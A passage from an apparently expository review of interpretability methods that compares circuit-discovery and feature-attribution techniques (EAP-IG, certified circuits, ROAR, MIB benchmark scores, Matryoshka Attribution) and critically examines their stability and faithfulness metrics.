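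Averaging reduces both. If prompts are independent, the mean over 100 of them has a standard error of 5% when the standard deviation is half the mean, and 10% when the two are equal. That would be accurate enough for many purposes, but errors of this size can change which edges make the cutoff. If two edges have true scores of 1.00 and 0.95 and only one fits into the circuit, a 10% error can easily reverse their order.

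Méloux and colleagues then tested how much EAP-IG circuits change with the prompts. They bootstrapped the original prompts by drawing 100 new samples with replacement. They also generated new datasets and paraphrased the prompts. The table gives averages over the models and tasks.

| Change in the data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New datasets | 0.79 | 0.30 |
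| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Circuits varied more in the Llama models than in GPT-2 small, and instruction tuning made little difference. It is doubtful whether the averages support Méloux and colleagues' inference that the general mechanism is more robust to changes in wording than individual edges are to sampling. New datasets of the same size should normally vary at least as much as repeated samples from one dataset, so something else about the data or procedure probably contributed to the difference. The average for paraphrases also excludes subject-verb agreement, one of the three tasks, because its prompts were too simple to paraphrase. Circuits for that task had errors above 0.7 in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so the lower average for paraphrases may partly reflect easier tasks.

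They suggest treating a circuit as stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples, but call this threshold tentative. It is demanding for small circuits, because two ten-edge circuits that share eight edges have an index of only 0.67. The index also counts every edge equally, so a circuit can score below 0.8 even if its most important edges never change. Reporting how often each edge appears would show whether those edges are stable.

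### Certified circuits

Anani and colleagues use these frequencies to choose the circuit. Their method works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Make many random subsamples of the examples, deleting each example with probability p.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on each subsample.
3. Include a component if it appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, and exclude it if it is absent from more than a share τ.
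4. Abstain on all other components, which also leaves them out of the circuit.

The guarantee covers up to r edits to the original dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The formula holds because a subsample leaves out all r edited examples with probability pʳ, and the edits then have no effect. The share of circuits that contain a component can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If the share started above τ, it stays above one half as long as pʳ ≥ 1.5 − τ.

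For image classifiers, Anani and colleagues use p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. They estimate the shares from 1000 subsamples, with 99.9% confidence. Storing and reusing the network's passes keeps the running time at about 2.4 times that of a single run.

Their theorem states that every certified decision stays the same after up to r edits, but the argument above shows only that a majority for inclusion can't become a majority for exclusion. Suppose an algorithm always includes a certain neuron unless the sample contains one misleading photograph. If the dataset doesn't contain that photograph, the algorithm includes the neuron in 100% of subsamples. If an edit adds the photograph and it appears in 40% of subsamples, the neuron's share falls to 60%. That is still a majority, but it is below τ, so the method abstains and the neuron leaves the circuit after a single edit.

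Larger guarantees require deleting more data. Anani and colleagues report values of r up to 59, for which the formula requires p to be at least 98.8%. Each subsample then contains little more than 1% of the examples, which is practical only for large datasets. Certification also can't detect irrelevant edges that the algorithm picks every time.

The certified circuits were smaller than ordinary ones. In GPT-2 small, they matched the 100% accuracy of EAP-IG circuits on three language tasks while using 38% to 75% fewer edges. For ResNet-101 on ImageNet, they reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the components, while the ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70% of the components.

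The image accuracies are hard to interpret because each circuit was tested only on images of its own class. A circuit that output "crocodile" for every image would score 100% on crocodiles. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, the certified circuits reached 94% accuracy while the full network reached 7%, so the circuits don't reproduce the network's behavior on those images.

Rerunning the discovery on different images of the same classes was a better test of stability. The certified circuits generally overlapped more with their originals than the ordinary circuits did, and the overlap varied less between classes. The exception was ImageNet-O, where both kinds of circuit varied widely.

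## How the two families are tested against each other

A stable attribution can still be wrong, and a trained network has no known correct scores to compare it with, so researchers test attributions indirectly. Most tests change part of the input or the network and check whether the output responds as the scores predict. Such a test is an intervention, so it favors methods that use the same intervention.

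### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes features in order of their scores, highest first, and records the output after each removal. If the scores are good, the output should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the output curve is better. An insertion test starts from the baseline and adds the features in the same order. The output should then rise quickly, so a larger area is better. Comprehensiveness, which Edin and colleagues used, is a deletion test on tokens.

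Occlusion scores each feature by the drop in output when that feature alone is removed. A deletion test also starts by removing one feature, so no method can beat occlusion on that first step if the test and occlusion use the same replacement value. This guarantee doesn't cover later steps, because features interact. For f = min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.4x₃ at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of 0, occlusion gives the three features 0, 0 and 0.4, while Integrated Gradients (IG) gives them 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4.

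| Order | Output during deletion | Deletion area | Output during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₃, x₁, x₂ (occlusion) | 1.4, 1, 1, 0 | 2.7 | 0, 0.4, 1.4, 1.4 | 2.5 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ (IG) | 1.4, 1.4, 0.4, 0 | 2.5 | 0, 1, 1, 1.4 | 2.7 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 1.4, 1.4, 1, 0 | 3.1 | 0, 1, 1.4, 1.4 | 3.1 |

Occlusion scores better on the first deletion, but IG scores better on both tests overall because it ranks the two redundant features together. The third order is the best possible for insertion and the worst possible for deletion. No single ranking can be best for both tests, because insertion scores are better when one redundant feature is added early and the other last, while deletion scores are better when both are removed early.

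### Retraining after removal

Removing pixels also produces images unlike any in the training data, so the output may fall because the image is strange and not because the pixels mattered. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, addressed this with a test called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute attributions for every training and test image.
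2. Replace the highest-scoring share of pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new network was trained on images with mean-coloured gaps, so these gaps are no longer outside its training distribution. If its accuracy still falls, the removed pixels contained information that the rest of the image lacked. Hooker and colleagues found that the gradient and IG did no better than choosing pixels at random. Ordinary SmoothGrad did no better than the method it averaged, but a version that averages squared gradients did much better.

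But ROAR tests a different network from the one the attributions explain. Suppose x₂ is a copy of x₁ and the original network reads only x₁. A correct attribution gives x₁ all the credit. A network retrained without x₁ learns to read x₂ and loses no accuracy, so the correct attribution fails the test. In Chen and colleagues' terms, ROAR rewards scores that are true to the data over scores that are true to the model. The new network can also learn from the shape of the removed region, such as the bird-shaped hole left when a bird's pixels are removed.

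### Testing sums of scores

Deletion curves use only the order of the scores. To test the sizes of the scores, Ancona and colleagues proposed sensitivity-n, which is unrelated to the Sensitivity axiom. A method satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set of n features, the features' scores add up to the change in output when all n are removed. In practice, researchers draw random sets of n features and compute the correlation between the summed scores and the change in output.

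Which method does better on the function in the table depends on n. With n = 1, occlusion matches the measured effects perfectly, while IG has a correlation of −1 with them because it gives its lowest score to the only feature with an effect. With n = 2, removing x₁ and x₂ lowers the output by 1, and removing either of the other pairs lowers it by 0.4. The IG scores for these three pairs sum to 1, 0.9 and 0.9, so their correlation with the measured effects is 1. The occlusion scores sum to 0, 0.4 and 0.4, so their correlation is −1. Ancona and colleagues found a milder form of this reversal in trained networks, where occlusion was better at finding the few most important features and IG was better at capturing the joint effects of larger sets.

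Infidelity, the squared prediction error that Yeh and colleagues defined, lets the user choose any distribution of changes to the input. In the same example, infidelity is 0 for occlusion if the changes remove one feature at a time, and 0 for IG if they remove all three together. For any chosen distribution, a least-squares regression of the output changes on the input changes gives the scores with the lowest infidelity, so a researcher could compute the best scores directly from the test. Ranking methods by infidelity mostly measures how closely they match the chosen changes.

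### Eight metrics on one image classifier

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares many methods on ImageNet photographs, with each method tuned on 50 images and tested on 565 others. Three of the eight metrics measure agreement with a hand-drawn outline of the object, three are deletion tests, and two measure stability. The table gives four of these metrics for a vision transformer. The first three are the share of attribution inside the outline, how often the highest-scoring point lies inside it, and the area under the deletion curve for the first 20% of removals.

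| Method | Inside outline (higher is better) | Top point inside (higher is better) | Deletion area (lower is better) | Max-sensitivity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.411 | 0.361 | 8.08 | 1.290 |
| IG | 0.458 | 0.513 | 7.93 | 1.090 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.517 | 0.706 | 7.02 | 0.597 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.961 | 7.50 | 0.897 |
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 0.855 | 6.43 | 0.456 |
| Attention rollout | 0.447 | 0.565 | 8.06 | 0.208 |
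| New method | 0.711 | 0.825 | 7.48 | 0.729 |

SmoothGrad ranks first, IG second and the gradient third on all eight metrics, so the choice of metric doesn't change the ranking of these three methods on this network. The choice of test still matters, since SmoothGrad had no such advantage in ROAR, although the two studies used different networks. The size of the gaps also depends on the network. On VGG-16, an older convolutional classifier, the gradient places 0.522 of its attribution inside the outline and SmoothGrad places 0.533, but their deletion areas are 10.96 and 9.24.

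The order does change when the comparison includes an interventional method. KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by replacing random sets of image regions with the mean colour and fitting a regression to the outputs. It beats SmoothGrad on all three outline metrics but loses to it on all three deletion tests and both stability metrics. If deletion tests favoured causal methods in general, we would expect the opposite. One likely reason is that KernelSHAP gives each of about 80 regions a single score, so it can't rank the pixels within a region. The regions also help it on the second metric, where a hit requires only one pixel of the top region to lie inside the outline. KernelSHAP lost its lead when the researchers instead drew one random pixel from that region.

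Outline metrics have another weakness: they penalize attribution to the background even when the network relies on it. The new method, a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, has a temperature setting that controls how strongly attribution concentrates on the dominant paths through the network. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised the share of attribution inside the outline from 0.461 to 0.723, but the version tuned for the outline did worse than AttnLRP on deletion and stability. The authors acknowledge that sharper maps can leave out evidence that the network uses. Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Attention rollout, which follows attention weights through the layers, is the most stable baseline but does hardly better than the plain gradient on deletion.

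### Networks with a planted mechanism

A researcher who builds a network to use a known mechanism can check attributions against that mechanism. *InterpBench*, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues published in 2024, is a collection of small transformers trained to carry out given algorithms in chosen components. Training uses interchange interventions to give those components the right roles and make the others irrelevant. Interventions therefore still define the correct answer, but they do so before anyone chooses an attribution method.

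The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside the circuit. Random edge scores give an AUROC of about 0.5. A valid AUROC depends on translating the known mechanism into edges correctly. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that copying the edges listed for an InterpBench task can leave out signals that the original components send. In one task, preserving the computation required 587 edges instead of the 30 listed.

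These networks are also much smaller than language models, and they learned their mechanisms under unusual training conditions. A method that finds a tidy planted circuit may do worse on a circuit that ordinary training has spread over many redundant components.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) tests attributions on ordinary language models, where nobody knows the true circuit. Its circuit track covers 12 combinations of model and task.

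| Task | What the model must do | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | Name the person who receives an object | GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B, Llama-3.1 8B |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | Llama |
| Multiple choice (MCQA) | Pick the letter of a colour stated in the question | Qwen, Gemma, Llama |
| ARC, easy | Answer a school science question | Gemma, Llama |
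| ARC, challenge | Answer a harder one | Llama |

GPT-2 small answers 92% of the IOI prompts correctly but at most 10% of the prompts in any other task, so there is little point in looking for the circuits behind those other tasks in this model. Mueller and colleagues left Qwen and Gemma out of the arithmetic task because these models split numbers into single digits.

Every prompt in MIB comes with fixed counterfactual prompts. In a multiple-choice question, the counterfactual may change the order of the answers or the letters that label them. To test a circuit, MIB patches everything outside it with activations from the counterfactual run. Mueller and colleagues note that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. If the IOI counterfactual replaces a name with a random one, the circuit has to distinguish the right name from a random name rather than from the other name in the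 sentence.

Let m be the logit difference between the original answer and the counterfactual answer. The faithfulness of a circuit C is

f(C) = [m(C) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(full model) − m(empty circuit)]

Suppose the full model's logit for the original answer is 3 higher than its logit for the counterfactual answer. With every component patched, this difference is −3, so the empty circuit scores −3. A circuit with a difference of 1.5 has a faithfulness of (1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 0.75. Faithfulness can exceed 1 if a circuit leaves out the heads that suppress the original answer. Such a circuit might reach a difference of 6, for a faithfulness of 1.5.

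Whether 1.5 is better than 1 depends on the aim, so MIB has two summary scores. Both use circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. With k as the share of edges in the circuit, the circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the circuit-model distance (CMD) are

CPR = ∫ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

A high CPR means the method finds components that promote the behaviour. A low CMD means its circuits behave like the full model, including the effects of components that work against the answer. Averaging over circuit sizes avoids choosing a cutoff for each method.

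### Exact patching beside gradient estimates

Exact edge patching takes a forward pass for every edge, so Mueller and colleagues could run it in only three of the 12 combinations, plus a small transformer that they trained with a planted IOI circuit. The table compares it with edge attribution patching (EAP) and two versions of EAP-IG, a variant that averages gradients along a path. One version moves the input embeddings, and the other moves activations inside the network. All the methods use counterfactual activations. The first three rows give CMD, where lower is better, and the last gives AUROC, where higher is better.

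| Setting | Random | Exact patching | EAP | EAP-IG, inputs | EAP-IG, activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Planted IOI circuit | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.81 |

EAP and EAP-IG began as approximations of exact patching that needed less compute, yet exact patching is only slightly ahead of them in GPT-2 and far behind in Qwen. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They ran exact patching on fewer examples because it took so long, and it measures each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when many edges are patched together. The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because a method that learns a mask over many edges at once also did worse than EAP-IG on most of these tests.

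The AUROC of 0.28 is harder to explain because it means that circuit edges tend to rank below the others. Using too few examples would make the ranking noisier, which should push the AUROC towards 0.5, not below it. The measurements do seem to contain information about the circuit, since reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.72. Perhaps the circuit edges rank low because many of them have negative effects.

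MIB also provides direct evidence of circularity. EAP can estimate the effect of replacing an activation with either its counterfactual value or its mean. On IOI in GPT-2, its CMD was 0.03 with counterfactual values and 0.29 with means. Mueller and colleagues expected this, since the benchmark patches with counterfactual values. On the planted circuit, where the correct edges are known, the advantage disappeared, with an AUROC of 0.73 for counterfactual values and 0.78 for means. This result comes from only one small network, but it suggests that part of the gap in GPT-2 arises because EAP used the same kind of replacement values as the benchmark.

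The 2025 BlackboxNLP workshop ran a shared task on MIB. Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, averaged the edge scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. They also used EAP-IG scores as the starting point for edge pruning, which learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. Their best entry averaged all four sets of scores. The table gives CPR on the hidden test set, with the average CMD in the last column.

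| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | MCQA, Qwen-2.5 | Average CPR | Average CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| Average of three gradient methods | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 | 0.04 |
| Edge pruning started from EAP-IG | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 | 0.04 |
| Average of all four | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 | 0.03 |

About three quarters of the best entry's gain in CPR comes from GPT-2. Mondorf and colleagues describe the entry's CMD as the lowest on the leaderboard, but after rounding it ties with EAP-IG. They chose the edge-pruning settings that minimized CMD minus CPR on validation data. Because CPR varies much more than CMD here, this mostly favors circuits that outperform the full model.

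Mueller and colleagues ran exact patching in these same three settings. On the public test set, EAP-IG had a CPR of 1.85, 1.63 and 1.16. Edin and colleagues reported scores for exact patching that are higher than EAP-IG's in GPT-2 and lower in Qwen, so CPR leads to the same conclusion as CMD.

### Learning the ranking directly

If the aim is a good score for whole circuits, a method can train for it. In *Matryoshka Attribution*, which appeared in September 2026, Arora and colleagues give every component a score, initially 0, and repeat these steps:

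1. Draw a random budget k between 1 and n − 1, where n is the number of components.
2. Turn each score s into a mask value α = σ(s + c), where σ is the sigmoid and the shift c makes the mask values add up to k.
3. Run the model on a prompt, mixing α of each component's own activation with 1 − α of its activation from the counterfactual prompt.
4. Measure how well the model still gives the original answer, and change the scores by gradient descent to improve it.

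For components with scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives mask values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. Every component's value rises with the budget, so each circuit contains the circuits for smaller budgets. The final evaluation instead uses a hard cutoff, which keeps the k highest-scoring components and fully patches the rest.

The method uses both interventions and derivatives, and its first step is closely related to IG. When all scores are 0, every mask value is k/n, so every component is the same fraction of the way from its counterfactual activation to its own. The gradient for a component's score is then proportional to

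gᵢ − (mean of g over all components)

where gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the activation, multiplied by the difference between the component's own activation and the counterfactual one. Random budgets average this product over different points between the two runs, as IG does. Arora and colleagues prove that the expected scores after one step of plain gradient descent equal centred IG scores, with the path weighted by how often each budget occurs. Centring subtracts the mean, so IG scores of 5, 2 and −1 would become 3, 0 and −3. Later steps depart from IG because the components no longer move together.

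The method averaged a CPR of 5.6 on MIB's hidden test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up, and led in every combination of model and task, by 46% to 343%. The prompts were new, but the training maximized the same logit difference, under the same kind of counterfactual patching, that MIB uses for scoring. The result therefore shows that direct training is much better at producing circuits with a high CPR, but it doesn't show that the scores assigned to components better estimate what each one does in the intact model.

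A CPR of 5.6 is also strange as a measure of faithfulness. The circuit sizes span almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so the average faithfulness over all sizes is about 5.6, while a perfect copy of the model would score 1. These circuits strongly promote the original answer, but they don't behave like the model, since their average CMD must be at least 4.6, compared with about 0.7 for the random circuits in MIB.

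Arora and colleagues themselves make a similar criticism of CPR. Because the logit difference has no upper limit, very high faithfulness at some circuit sizes can offset low faithfulness at others. Large circuits also dominate the score, since about 90% of the range of circuit sizes lies above 10%. Even a random ranking has a CPR of about 0.25, because faithfulness must rise to 1 as the last half of the edges enters the circuit.

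They propose a metric called compactness, which is the share of prompts on which the circuit scores the original answer above the counterfactual one, averaged over circuit sizes on a logarithmic scale. The logarithmic scale gives circuits with more than 10% of the components one third of the weight instead of nine tenths. By compactness, the new method was better than IG for some kinds of component and slightly worse for others. Drawing small budgets more often during training put it ahead of IG but somewhat lowered its CPR. The huge lead on the leaderboard therefore depends heavily on the choice of metric. However, compactness does not capture effects too small to change which answer scores higher.

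Despite its weak results elsewhere, exact patching was among the stronger baselines when Arora and colleagues compared rankings of whole attention heads and MLP layers. Its ranking resembled the one their own method learned. The weaker gradient methods agreed with the learned ranking about attention heads and disagreed with it mainly about MLP layers.

Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to their method. The theorem shows that a complete and linear attribution method can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a model responds to local changes. They first argue that only the order of their scores matters, so the scores don't have to satisfy completeness or linearity. This is a weak defence, because subtracting the mean from IG scores also breaks completeness and leaves their order unchanged. Their second argument is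 stronger. Their method optimizes directly for the task at hand, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommended. But this defence applies only to that task, and a ranking trained to keep circuits working under patching isn't guaranteed to predict the effect of patching a single head.

### Whether a faithful circuit is the mechanism

A circuit can have perfect faithfulness even if the intact model doesn't use it. In the earlier example a + (1 − a)b, b is a backup for a, and both activations are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. The full model outputs 1 and the empty circuit outputs 0. The circuit that contains only b also outputs 1, because patching a to 0 activates the backup. Its faithfulness is therefore 1, although b contributes nothing to the intact model's output.

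Geng and colleagues studied a related failure in October 2026. They asked whether the worse of two circuits of equal size can get the better faithfulness score. They measured faithfulness by the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model on 100 prompts. To judge which circuit was better, they replaced everything outside each circuit with activations from unrelated prompts, which they call resampling, and counted how often the circuit gave the full model's answer on 100 other prompts. For Greater-Than, they counted valid completions instead.

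The researchers ran several discovery methods 30 times per task and cut each circuit to the size of the one found in earlier research. The table gives average performance on the held-out prompts, in percent. ACDC is the search that patches edges one at a time.

| Task | Earlier circuit | ACDC | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99.0 | 94.7 | 90.5 | 98.1 |
| Greater-Than | 99.7 | 98.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 |
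| Docstring | 34.0 | 36.0 | 27.9 | 34.5 |
| Acronyms | 87.7 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 83.0 |

ACDC, which uses exact interventions, did better than EAP on all four tasks. It did better than EAP-IG on two of them and worse on the other two. EAP-IG did better than ACDC on all ten InterpBench tasks in the study. The docstring circuit that humans found reproduces only about a third of the model's answers, so agreement with a published circuit is a doubtful standard.

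Geng and colleagues then compared pairs of circuits from the same method. With resampling, the worse circuit got the better faithfulness score in 15.9% of the pairs for EAP, 24.4% for EAP-IG, 20.6% for ACDC and 13.2% for Edge-SP, which learns a mask. In these pairs, the differences were mostly small. For EAP-IG, the worse circuit trailed by 1.1 percentage points on average, or about three answers in 300, since they tested each prompt with three sets of replacement activations. Many of these reversals may therefore be sampling error between nearly equal circuits.

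Changing the type of ablation had much larger effects. In a separate experiment, they made new circuits by swapping edges in and out of the published ones. On Greater-Than, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was the worse one in 4.4% of pairs with resampling but in 53.4% with zero ablation, and those circuits were worse by 25.5 percentage points on average. Zero-ablation faithfulness scores on this task were no better than chance at predicting how circuits behave under resampling.

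They attribute the reversals to "context distortion", in which the replaced signals change the inputs that the circuit's components receive. To test this, they took 100 pairs of circuits that faithfulness had misranked on both sets of prompts and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. In 96 pairs, at least one restoration gave the better circuit the higher faithfulness score on both sets. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

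This shows that the ranking depends on the surrounding signals, but it is weaker evidence that distortion caused the original errors. With resampling, the faithfulness score and the test of behaviour use the same altered context, so the context alone can't explain why they disagree. The search also tried up to 50 restorations per pair, and running it on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily a restoration can also reverse a correct ranking. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that they test only behaviour, and that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing its mechanism.

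Testing for a mechanism requires a claim about what the components compute, and MIB's second track tests such claims. In one task, a researcher proposes that certain activations record whether the model needs to carry a one when it adds two numbers. The benchmark runs the model on 17 + 25, which needs a carry, and replaces those activations with their values from 30 + 47, which doesn't. If the proposal is right, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Directions in activation space trained to match the proposed variable did best on this track, while the units of sparse autoencoders did no better than ordinary neurons.
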